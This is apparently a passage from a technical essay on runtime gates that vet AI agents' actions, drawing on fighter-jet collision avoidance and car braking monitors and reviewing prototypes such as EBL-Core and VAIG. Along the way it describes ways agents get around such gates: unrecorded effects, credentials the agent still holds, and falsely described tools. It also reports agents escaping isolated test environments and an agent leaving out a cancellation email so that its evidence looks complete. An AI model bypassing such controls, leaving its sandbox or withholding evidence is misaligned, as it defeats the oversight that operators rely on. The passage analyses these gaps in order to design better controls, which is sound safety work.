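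A gate in the kernel can in principle monitor almost every route, but it can detect only that a program is opening a file or a connection, not that the purpose is to pay a plumber. The kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested also checked only seven of the 15 test actions. The test actions covered four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other routes are based on analysis of the designs.

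Controlling what a route needs may be easier than finding every route. A payment needs the user's banking password, so an agent without the password can't pay anyone even if it reaches the bank's website. In this approach, called exclusive credentials, only the executor holds the keys needed to cause an effect, and it uses them only after the gate approves.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, use exclusive credentials to prove that a record of actions is complete. Their lemma has four conditions: (1) every lasting change within a declared boundary requires the executor's credentials; (2) no other credentials can make such a change; (3) before each change, the executor sends an entry to a recorder and waits for a signed receipt; and (4) nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key. Together, these imply that an entry precedes every such change. The proof takes one sentence,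 and all the difficulty is in meeting the conditions. The assistant that sends email from the user's open webmail page violates the second condition, since her logged-in session is itself a credential.

Permissions can also be limited to one use. Fernandez's protocol requires a new token for each action, and EBL-Core, a published demonstrator, issues single-use grants. A stolen single-use token is much less useful to an attacker than a stolen password.

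### Approval from outside

Keeping the key from the agent achieves little if the executor can approve its own requests. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (F. B., 2026) therefore proposes that approval come from an authority outside the "executor trust domain". The document is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It isn't a standard, and it expires on 17 November 2026 unless someone updates or replaces it.

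The draft has six requirements. Execution must not begin without an allow decision, and that decision must come from outside the executor's domain. A denial, a timeout or missing evidence must stop the action. The executor must not be able to approve its own action or to bypass, overwrite or forge the approval. The decision must exist beforehand and apply to the action that the executor carries out. A verifier must be able to tell approved executions from unapproved ones. If execution can proceed without outside approval, or the executor can issue that approval itself, F. B. calls the arrangement a "surrogate boundary", however good its records are.

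This is a useful test, but the draft never defines a trust domain. Two services on separate machines might count as separate domains until an inspector finds that the same administrator's password controls both. The requirements also don't rule out the budget race. An outside authority could approve Alice's and Bob's transfers in advance, each bound to an exact action, and the total could still reach 11, because an external approval isn't necessarily atomic.

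### What a signed record proves

Rhodes and Kang's main proposal is a signed record that another program can check. It consists of a contract stating what the agent may do, a stream of events, and the information needed to replay them. Each event includes a digest of the one before it, so altering an old event breaks the link to the next. A validator checks, among other things, that the contract was in force, that a signed approval covers every recorded effect, and that no recorded effect follows a refusal.

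Suppose the record contains the gate's signed approval for 150 euros, followed by the executor's entry for the payment. If the signing keys are secure and the gate and recorder work properly, an auditor can conclude that the gate approved this request before the recorded payment and that nobody has altered the entries since. This doesn't establish that the plumber received 150 euros, because the entry is only the executor's account of what it did, and the bank statement is better evidence of the payment. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) also separates authorisation from effect, and requires a system to observe and validate the effect after authorising the attempt.

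An intact record doesn't show that nothing else happened either. If the executor pays the plumber after a refusal and records the payment, the validator finds the violation. If it makes the payment without recording it, there is nothing for the validator to find. Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their main theorem. They bound the probability that an attacker can produce a record that passes validation despite a violation:

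*P ≤ broken cryptography + unrecorded effect + undeclared input + clock failure*,

where each term stands for the probability of that failure. The first is negligible if the cryptography is sound. They give no values for the other three, which depend on how well the operator manages passwords, instruments the software and keeps the recorder's clock in order.

Their validator rejected all the faulty records in 10,000 trials with altered events and 10,000 with writes that skipped the gate. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design. The writes that skipped the gate were still in the record, so the trials didn't test for unrecorded effects. A valid record also doesn't show that the contract was sensible, since a contract that permits harm can produce a valid record of harm.

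### Evidence for complete mediation

A proof about the policy engine cannot rule out a forgotten password or an open network connection that lets an action bypass the gate. Complete mediation depends on the particular deployment, so the operator has to establish it by analysing the configuration and testing the installed system.

Configuration analysis starts by mapping everything an agent can reach, which in *Who Holds the Pen?* means tools, programs and data stores. The paper claims prevention for a kind of action only if every reachable route to an equivalent effect goes through authorisation. Tests found 11 bypasses, all on routes that the claim excluded. Because finding a bypass is a reason to exclude a route, the absence of bypasses on the remaining routes is partly a result of the exclusions. The 11 bypasses are better evidence that testing is useful. *Context-to-Execution Integrity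 for LLM Agents* (2026) organises the work by kind of effect, such as files, network requests and software installation, checks each for bypasses, and makes no claim about routes outside the gate.

Analysis alone can be badly wrong. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026) claimed that its gate covered all 123 paths. Its author later counted the paths in the running system, found that the gate covered 43 of 59, and withdrew the claim.

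*ZeroGate* recommends that the operator try to reach the protected service with the agent's own credentials, then switch the gate off and check that no other program can carry out the protected action. Toyoda and colleagues compare the gate's decisions with an independent record from the operating system's kernel. An effect in that record without a matching decision reveals a bypass. Before each run, they also submit an action that the policy must refuse, because a gate that has started may not yet be enforcing anything. These tests can find a route around the gate but can't prove that none exists.

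OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated test environments had reached other organisations' real systems. OpenAI reported this in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic in a July disclosure. Evidence that a deployment is isolated, or that its gate covers every route, also goes out of date. A new tool, password or network rule can open another route, so the operator has to repeat the analysis and the tests whenever the configuration changes.

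## What happens after a refusal: fallback controllers in physical systems

A gate that covers every route and decides every case correctly can still do harm by refusing. Blocking an email usually carries little risk, because nothing changes outside the assistant and the user can correct the draft and send it later. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving whatever the gate decides. If the gate refuses a steering command in a bend, the wheels stay at their old angle and the car may leave the road.

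A gate on a car needs a fallback and must refuse early enough for the fallback to work. Control engineers call this method runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a filter on the commands of a primary controller that isn't fully verified, such as a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.

### Safe now and safe from now on

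A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no command can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies a safety rule, such as not hitting the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which a given controller can keep the system within that rule forever. The car's state is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

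"The car must not hit the wall" is a safety property in the technical sense, but the collision isn't a command that the gate can refuse. Like the passage of time, it is an event the gate can only observe. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that by the time a monitor recognises a coming violation, the machine may no longer be able to avoid it. The gate therefore has to enforce a stricter rule and keep the machine inside the safe set. It does so in four steps:

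1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the machine safe from that state onward.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, a switch hands control to the fallback, or a filter alters the command.

The safety proof resembles the one for the transfer cap. Suppose the fallback can keep the machine safe now. The monitor allows a proposed command only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If the monitor refuses, the fallback takes over in the current state, which it can handle. By induction, the machine stays safe whatever the primary controller proposes, provided the monitor's predictions are right and the fallback works. The fallback also has to bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain. A car can stop, but an aeroplane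 has to circle and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit.

### Forty-two metres

Suppose a car approaches a wall at a speed *v* of 20 m/s. Its brakes take effect after a delay *τ* of 0.1 seconds and then slow it by *b* = 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

*vτ + v²/(2b) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres*.

The monitor must refuse any command that leaves less than the stopping distance. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the wall is 45 metres away. Holding the same speed until the next check would leave 43 metres, so the monitor allows it. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would also leave about 43 metres, but the car would then be travelling at 20.3 m/s and would need 43.2 metres to stop, so the monitor refuses. At the next check, the wall is 43 metres away and holding the speed would leave 41 metres, so the monitor refuses that as well. The fallback then brakes, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

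This works only if the sensors and the model of the brakes are exact. Let the speed reading be too low by up to *e_v* and the distance reading too high by up to *e_d*, and use the longest delay and the weakest braking that could occur. The monitor then has to keep a measured distance of at least

*e_d + (v + e_v)τ_max + (v + e_v)²/(2b_min)*.

The table adds one illustrative error at a time.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance needed at a measured 20 m/s |
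|---|---|
| No errors | 42.0 m |
| Speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low | 44.1 m |
| Also, distance reading up to 1 m too high | 45.1 m |
| Also, braking as weak as 4 m/s² | 55.6 m |
| Also, a delay of up to 0.3 s | 59.7 m |

Weak brakes matter most here, and they are an error in the model rather than in a sensor. If the model and the sensors are exact, the cautious car stops almost 18 metres short of the wall, which only inconveniences its passengers. Errors outside the assumed limits are dangerous. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car would need more than 200 metres to stop, and a monitor designed for at least 4 m/s² would let it drive on until a crash was unavoidable.

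### Switches and filters

The braking monitor uses the Simplex architecture, in which a switch chooses between a complex controller and a simple, trusted one. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) cites the Boeing 777, which runs its more complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

A designer can work out the safe set in advance, as with the stopping-distance formula, or have the monitor simulate the fallback each time it decides. According to Hobbs and colleagues, working out the set in advance quickly becomes intractable for complicated machines. Simulation is easier and adapts better to changing surroundings, but a long simulation is more sensitive to measurement errors. In the design by Abate and colleagues, the primary controller may take the machine outside the region the fallback covers if it also proposes a sequence of commands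 that leads back. The monitor simulates this sequence and stores it. If the controller's next proposal has no verified way back, the monitor uses the stored sequence.

The designer also has to decide when the fallback returns control. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the machine may alternate rapidly between gentle driving and full braking. The delivery vehicle in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) makes an emergency stop if its laser sensors detect an obstacle within its braking zone or its camera image is too blurred, and only a human safety driver can then release the brake.

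A filter can intervene more gradually with a control barrier function. Let the machine's state *x* change at the rate

*ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u*,

where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the state changes without it, and *g* describes the effect of the command. The designer chooses a function *h* that is zero or more exactly when the state is in the safe set. The barrier condition is

*∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0*.

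Here *∇h* is the gradient of *h*, so the first term is the rate at which *h* changes. The function *α* is strictly increasing, with *α(0) = 0*. The condition lets *h* fall while the machine is inside the safe set, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as the machine nears the edge and is zero there. The filter sends the command closest to the primary controller's proposal among those that satisfy the condition.

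For the car, let *d* be the distance to the wall and *u* the acceleration, and leave out the delay. A suitable function is *h = d − v²/10*, the distance left over after full braking. With *α(h) = h*, the condition becomes

*−v − vu/5 + h ≥ 0*.

At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, *h* is 20 and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it has to brake at the full 5 m/s². Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere inside the safe set, so the filter always has at least one command it can permit.

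Choosing *h* is the hard part. If the designer used only the distance, *h = d*, the condition would not contain *u*, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. To handle disturbances, Hobbs and colleagues require the condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. If slopes and worn brakes could change the car's acceleration by up to 1 m/s², *h* would become *d − v²/8*, and full braking would have to begin at 50 metres instead of 40.

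A shield applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error (here "policy" means the learned rule for choosing actions, not the gate's rules). Engineers can reduce the program's reward when it does something dangerous, but that only discourages the behaviour. A shield replaces the dangerous action before it takes effect, even during training. Hobbs and colleagues say that how best to include a shield in training is still an open question. For instance, a policy that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid a wall by itself.

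The Robotarium, a laboratory of small robots that outsiders program over the internet, is a close physical counterpart of a gate on an untrusted agent. Its operators use a barrier filter instead of verifying each visitor's code. The filter keeps the robots from colliding while changing the visitor's commands as little as possible.

### Evidence from the controller

A monitor needs the wall's position to check the stopping distance. Simplex normally gets this from the machine's perception software. On an autonomous car, that software is often a large neural network, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that engineers can verify, that steps in only when necessary, and that prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own perception software can't meet all three goals. In snow, for example, a simple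 monitor may brake for snowflakes or overlook a motorcycle, while one that can tell them apart is too complex to verify.

Certified Control leaves perception to the complex controller, which must submit a certificate of sensor readings as evidence for each proposed action. The sensor signs the readings, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any. The monitor only has to check that the evidence is convincing, which is much easier than finding it.

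Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The car's controller proposes to continue straight ahead and removes the readings it attributes to snow. The monitor then checks that every remaining point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that no gap between them exceeds a set size. An obstacle larger than the permitted gap would block some of the laser pulses. If the controller mistakes the obstacle for snow and removes those readings, the certificate will have a gap too large to pass the monitor's check.

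The monitor accepted certificates for a clear road when paper confetti stood in for snow. When the researchers made the controller wrongly discard readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the part of the controller that prepares the certificate has 2,162. This comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's simplicity, since 2,064 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. But nobody has to verify the libraries either, because the monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on them.

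The team proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They also used a solver to confirm, for up to 100 points, that any certificate that passes the checks rules out a sufficiently wide and tall obstacle within the stopping distance. A thin pole can still fit between the points, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The sensor, the brakes and the low-level software remain in the trusted computing base. If a controller fault leaves the monitor without a good certificate, the monitor stops the car even on a clear road, which is a problem wherever stopping is risky.

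### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-documented system of this kind in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The pilot is the primary controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

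In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's automatic recovery system then pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service in 2014, testers completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The saves are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies. The 98% figure is harder to assess, because the laboratory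 helped develop the system and does not report the number of missed or needless recoveries alongside it. The system is now on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* described the F-16 version as still being expanded and upgraded.

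The designers of the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not pull up during a landing or aerial refuelling, or if a part it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Needless recoveries can also lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to define a recovery as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed. That limit leaves little room for a margin like the one that took the car from 42 metres to nearly 60.

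A fallback that avoids one danger may create another. Pulling up to avoid the ground can take an aircraft into forbidden airspace or toward another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe some systems that deal with the most urgent danger first and others that choose a manoeuvre that accounts for all the dangers together. The second kind can produce better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

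### What ASTM F3269 asks for

Engineers who want to use such an architecture on a drone can follow ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the unverified part the complex function and surrounds it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. These surrounding components must all be "assured", which means that sufficient evidence shows they were developed with an acceptable level of rigour. A safety assessment determines that level.

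Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who worked on the draft of this edition, explain that the four components need the level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and the fallback have to meet the strictest level. The saving is that they can be much simpler than the autopilot. ASTM also expects operators to be able to upgrade the complex function without reopening most of the approval, which would suit AI models that change every few months. (Industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508 also deal with separating control from protection.)

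For every condition in which the drone will operate, the draft requires both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a drone that can only respond by landing immediately has a safe fallback over an empty field but not over a crowd.

The standard distinguishes the limit the system must never exceed from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. For the car, the limit is the wall, and the threshold is the stopping distance from the wall plus the margin for error. Exceeding the limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, whatever the complex function did. Several such systems can operate together only if they don't compete to control the same output, a condition the purchasing agent's three gates would not meet.

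F3269 gives an applicant requirements to verify and show to an authority, but following it doesn't certify a drone. The standard leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

### Agents whose effects cannot be undone

A gate on a software agent can also check whether an action would leave the agent with an acceptable next step. Once the assistant had emailed the plumber a promise to pay his last 40 euros, it had to break either the promise or the cap, so blocking the transfer came too late. Before allowing the email, the gate could have checked that the promised payment could still go through. But it would have needed a judge to recognise the promise, so this check would be less reliable than the cap.

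The fallback for the plumber's payment could be a prepared message saying that the money will come tomorrow, when the cap resets. As with the aircraft, the fallback can conflict with another rule. If the user revokes the assistant's access before it sends the message, the revocation rule forbids the message too. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or have a person send the message.

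Some actions have no fallback once the agent has taken them. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's accounts, no later command can restore them. A tested backup is the counterpart of the stopping distance, and the gate can refuse the deletion unless one exists. Tether's disposable copy of the file system also makes changes to files reversible, but it can't recall an email that has reached its recipient. A delay before sending would give the user time to cancel, as long as the agent doesn't need the reply to continue its work.

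The calculation itself transfers less well. Engineers can measure how quickly a car brakes and set a lower limit on its braking. Nobody has a comparable limit on what a supplier will do after reading an email, or on how another company's software will react to a changed record. A gate's predictions can therefore be reliable for a versioned file or a reserved sum of money, but they are much less reliable for people and outside systems.

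Certified Control suggests a useful division of work for agents. The assistant could find the plumber's signed invoice, and a small policy engine could check the signature, account number and amount without interpreting the whole mailbox. However, the LiDAR certificate is convincing partly because missing readings leave a visible hole, and emails have no spatial layout that would reveal an omission. If the plumber later cancelled the invoice by email, the assistant could leave that message out, and the evidence would still look complete. The gate would need a separate source, such as the plumber's current list of unpaid invoices, to find out that the invoice is no longer due.

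Pilots trusted the collision system more because they could turn it off, and the user of an AI assistant may reasonably want the same control over its gate. But the pilot is also the primary controller, a role that the agent fills in an assistant, and the agent should not be able to operate the switch. If it could, the gate would fail Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

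## What existing demonstrators show and leave unproven

Many recent gates for AI agents are demonstrators, prototypes that show a gating idea can run but lack the evidence needed to rely on it. Tether has stronger evidence because its developers proved theorems about its policies and replayed hundreds of attacks against it. EBL-Core, the prototype Wu and colleagues released with their specification in September 2026, is more typical, though they are unusually clear about what it doesn't show.

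### A transfer through EBL-Core

EBL-Core specifies the step between an agent's proposal and the permission to carry it out. A small Python program applies the specification to one kind of action, financial transfers. In the worked example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes to send 7,500. The gate then computes

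*Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)*.

Here *x* is the finished action, and *I* is the treasury's request in structured form. *K* is a root policy, which caps transfers at 10,000. *P* is an operational policy, which can only tighten the root policy and in this case lowers the cap to 9,000. *Ev* is the evidence, *Ctx* covers other relevant facts such as the account balance, and *t* is the time. The gate may use only these inputs, so anyone who has them can repeat the decision. It returns a decision *d*, a reason *r* and a derivation *π*, which sets out the steps from the inputs to the decision.

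Each policy can also require evidence. The root policy requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money, and the operational policy also requires evidence that enough people have approved the transfer. The gate classifies each item of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. It allows the transfer if the inputs are well formed, the action fits the request, both policies permit it and all the required evidence is valid. A transfer of 9,500 would fit the request and the root policy, but the operational policy would block it.

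After a decision to allow the transfer, the executor still needs a grant, which is permission for one transfer. The program first creates an execution release contract, which records digests of the inputs, the decision and the period for which it is valid. A separate component can then check this contract and issue the grant. The grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final. When the executor presents the grant, the gate checks that the action, policies, evidence and context still match the contract. This check, the consumption of the grant and the transfer must happen as a single atomic operation.

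The rule about context could make the gate refuse too often. In the example, the context includes the exact balance and the ledger's version number. If a customer pays one dollar into the account after the decision, both change and the grant becomes useless, although the transfer is as safe as before. The version check that Zheng and colleagues tested blocked most harmless changes for the same reason. A busy treasury account might need a new decision for every attempt.

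### Tests by the people who wrote the rules

Wu and colleagues tested the program with 34 static vectors, which are fixed inputs with an expected decision and reason. All 34 gave the expected results, as did 15 lifecycle checks, such as trying to use an expired grant. In each of 100 further trials, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation and an attempt to use the grant were made at the same time, and no transfer followed a revocation.

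The trials with simultaneous requests are the most informative, because ordinary tests often miss timing errors. But the grants exist only in the memory of one program, where a single lock protects both the grant and a simulated transfer. A real bank's ledger is outside that lock, so the result doesn't show that a bank would pay only once.

Wu and colleagues also give short written proofs of six propositions. For example, they prove single use by arguing that the lock orders competing requests, that the first successful one consumes the grant, and that the grant is already consumed when any later request is processed. They acknowledge that several of the propositions follow directly from the checks in the rules. No proof connects the propositions to the Python code.

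The same team wrote the rules, the program and the expected answers. If they misunderstand what a rule should do, they can make the same mistake in all three, and every test will still pass. For instance, someone who believes that a daily cap applies to each account will write a test that accepts paying the plumber 500 euros into each of two accounts.

To catch some errors, Wu and colleagues wrote a second program that reaches each decision without calling the first. Both programs refused an input with an empty target field, but one treated it as malformed and the other as a mismatch with the request. However, the programs share the code that puts inputs into a standard form and computes digests. If that code ignored the payment network, a transfer on the wrong network would have the same digest as the approved one, and both programs could miss the difference. Wu and colleagues therefore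 don't claim that the programs are independent.

A perfect score can also follow from a gate's design, as LEANGUARD's did. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) gave four language models invalid proofs of authorisation. Two requested the protected action anyway in more than half of the trials, but the gate let none of these requests through, a result that the paper says "holds by construction". The models' behaviour after a refusal was less predictable. They chose a safe next step in all 257 cases, though each time they had received a fresh and reliable account of the situation.

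Tests are more convincing if they include something the developers don't control. *AID-Guard* reports tests of its prototype with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend, in which a separate program recorded the effects. However, the tests used synthetic credentials and ran on a computer that the developers trusted. Test cases from another team, or from paid attackers, would add evidence that the developers can't supply.

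The tests leave open the gaps that Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their specification, including whether the system has understood the user's intent and whether mediation is complete. They also don't show that the root policy is right, that the signing keys are safe or that the program is ready for production. If an earlier component misreads the request and enters the wrong recipient, EBL-Core will protect the payment to that recipient from any later change. Of the five claims people make when they call a gate safe, the tests directly address only the claim that the policy engine works correctly. For the claim about refusal, EBL-Core has only a rule that any safer alternative is a new action and needs its own approval.

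### Signed certificates for cloud infrastructure

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, apply a similar design to agents that manage cloud computers. In their example, an agent is trying to repair a failing service and wants to change firewall rules, add machines and replace database passwords. A component called the airlock turns each proposal into a precise contract *C*. Another component estimates how serious the consequences could be:

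*R(C) = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU*.

The five terms measure how much the change affects (*B*), any extra privileges (*P*), the sensitivity of the data (*D*), how hard the change is to reverse (*I*) and how uncertain the evidence is (*U*). Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. The score helps determine which checks the contract must pass, which can include human approval. The airlock then signs a certificate. Before making the change, a broker verifies the certificate, confirms that nobody has revoked it and checks that the system hasn't changed too much in the meantime.

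He and Yu ran 500 labelled contracts through a prototype in 2,500 attempts. They measured its speed, how quickly revocations spread, the overhead of the certificates, whether the records were complete enough to replay, and whether each contract went to the right set of checks. Only the last measurement helps show whether the prototype decides correctly, and it depends on the labels being right. They describe the results as preliminary and local.

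Their safety argument is a proof sketch with four assumptions: the cloud services accept changes only from the broker, the broker rejects invalid signatures, nobody has stolen the signing key, and the current policy determines the checks. If these hold, an agent can't change anything without passing the required checks. The argument is sound, but its first assumption, complete mediation, is the hardest to establish in a real installation.

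He and Yu leave the component that scores consequences outside the trusted computing base. This is correct for the claim that no change happens without a certificate, but wrong for the claim that dangerous changes receive stronger checks. If the component gives a dangerous change a low score, the change can go through weaker checks and still receive a valid certificate.

Refusal isn't necessarily safe here either, because the service in the example is already failing and will keep failing if the airlock refuses the repair. The contracts include rollbacks, but these only undo changes that have already happened, so they don't help when a repair is refused.

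The companion paper *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) explains that the certificate cannot stop an agent that has its own cloud credentials, because the agent can call the services directly. The certificate is then only a record for auditors. The paper's remedy is to let only the broker hold the credentials. He and Yu tested this broker on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Emergency accounts for human operators remain outside the scheme, so an inspector would have to examine them separately.

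Testing a few routes can't prove that an agent has no way around the gate. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, reports twelve boundary tests, including attempts to reach the target directly. The paper notes that the test code had the credential. The tests therefore don't show that an agent couldn't obtain it, or that the gate covers every program able to make changes.

### Counting states

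VALO Research Group, based in Stavanger, Norway, is seeking investors for a gate called VAIG. The group says on its website that the gate's core, written in the language Rust, is "formally verified in TLA+ over 4.78M states" with no violations. TLA+ is a language for describing designs so that a model checker can search their possible states.

A search of this kind can find sequences of events that no designer thought of, but the number of states is a poor measure of how much the search has proved. For example, the model of the transfer cap had 1,002 states because it counted in whole euros. Counting in hundredths of a cent would give it 10,000,002 states, more than twice VALO's figure, without proving anything more useful about the cap.

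The search also covers only the TLA+ description, not the Rust code, so it wouldn't detect a typing error in the Rust program. VALO's website describes no method for keeping the two consistent, such as the random tests that Cedar's engineers run. It also doesn't include the TLA+ description or define the "SafetyInvariant" that the group says holds in every state, so readers can't check that claim from the website. The group lists papers on Zenodo, a public repository that doesn't require peer review, and offers its benchmark report only under a non-disclosure agreement.

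A smaller search described on the same website is more informative because it found a specific fault. Rupp and Solland modelled MECHA, a scheme in which both a gate and a person must approve an action. In the first version, one rule lacked a condition, and the model checker found a sequence of steps in which an action went ahead after a veto. The corrected version had no violations in 16,900 states. This search also covers only a design.

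Deliberately breaking the design can also make such a result more convincing. *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling and replaying agents' actions, reports two runs of 6.4 million simulated steps without a violation. Its developers also removed or weakened ten parts of the design, one at a time, and each change produced the fault they had predicted. These tests show that the checks can detect at least those ten faults. The paper appropriately limits its conclusion to the bounds of the model.

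### Deterministic errors

VALO Research Group also advertises its gate as deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same decision, and gives the decision time as 43 nanoseconds. One part of the gate multiplies a confidence score by 10,000, so that 0.9134 becomes 9,134, and compares the result with a threshold. Neither determinism nor speed makes the score more accurate. If the score is too high because the model is confidently wrong, the gate will make the same mistake every time it receives that input.

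Simple facts about tools can be wrong too. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested a gate that relies on descriptions of what each tool does. When the descriptions were accurate, no unsafe action went through. When the testers falsely described a tool as read-only, unsafe actions got past the gate in most of the cases they tried. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) compares each description with a signed statement about the tool. The comparison can reveal later tampering, but it finds no difference if the signed statement was wrong from the start.

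*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an error of this kind at a Vietnamese bank. An agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Running the same names again would have given the same result. A simulation exposed the fault while the bank was testing the agent without letting it make real decisions.

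Determinism is useful because investigators can replay a wrong decision and find its cause. But it is a property of the policy engine, and it doesn't show that the policy or the facts the engine receives are correct.

### The prototypes compared

Some projects are at an even earlier stage. In an undated application on Manifund, a website for funding projects, Nicholas Evans asks for money to develop an external layer that would decide which outputs of an AI system are admissible. He says he has a working prototype that shows "measurable containment" under hostile prompts. The application includes no measurements, formal specification or error rates, so readers can't assess that claim. Evans developed the project alone with his own money. An independent technical review, which would be a reasonable way to obtain evidence, will take place only if he receives full funding.

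| Prototype | Specification | Proof | Link from proof to code | Mediation | Fallback | Independent review | Operating record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBL-Core, by Wu and colleagues | Formal rules, tried on one kind of transfer | Six short written proofs | Tests only | Assumed | Refusal; an alternative needs new approval | None reported | None |
| Sovereign Assurance Boundary, by He and Yu | Typed contracts and five invariants | Proof sketch | Prototype measurements | Assumed; depends on the broker | Refusal or escalation; rollback of completed changes | Authors' own evaluation | Local prototype runs |
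| VAIG, by VALO Research Group | Thresholds and a three-state design | Claimed search of 4.78 million states | None described | Depends on customers routing calls through it | Reduced operation or a halt | None described | Pilot in progress |
| Admissibility layer, by Evans | Aims in words | None offered | None offered | Not addressed | "Safe mode", without a specification | Planned if fully funded | Developer's own tests |

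None of the four prototypes comes with a tested fallback for a refused action or evidence of complete mediation in a working installation. How much evidence a gate needs in each column depends on how serious its failure would be, and safety standards express this as assurance levels. But certification requires independent review at every level, so none of these prototypes could yet support a certificate.

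### What demonstrators are good for

A demonstrator can be worth building even if nobody should rely on it, because developers must settle details to write working code that a diagram can leave vague. Those details can be small, as the dispute over an empty target shows. Wu and colleagues point out that two well-designed systems can disagree about which action someone approved, which version of the policy applied and when the approval expired. A shared format for approvals would let different companies' gates and executors work together.

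Building a prototype can also reveal requirements missing from the original idea. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, the developers connected their gate to a service that didn't recognise repeated requests. The service carried out an action twice even though the permission allowed only one use. The developers concluded that a single-use permission can't guarantee a single effect without the receiving service's help.

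*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses a stronger check, requiring a proof before an agent's tool call can run. The system's own control steps can change its state between the agent's observation and its call, so the proof must cover every active state that the model allows over a set number of these steps. The work also exposed conditions on the guarantee. It begins only when the contract starts, so the system must first reach a state that satisfies the contract, and no tool call runs until it does. The system also waits for each tool to finish before taking another control step, so a tool that never returns would stop the control steps too. A designer who needs a response within a fixed time would have to add a way to interrupt the tool.

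None of this shows that a gate makes an agent safer. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) reports 2,730 controlled trials of its prototype but states that they don't establish a safety rate for real use. Measuring the benefit requires running the agent on the same tasks with and without the gate, and the results can be disappointing.

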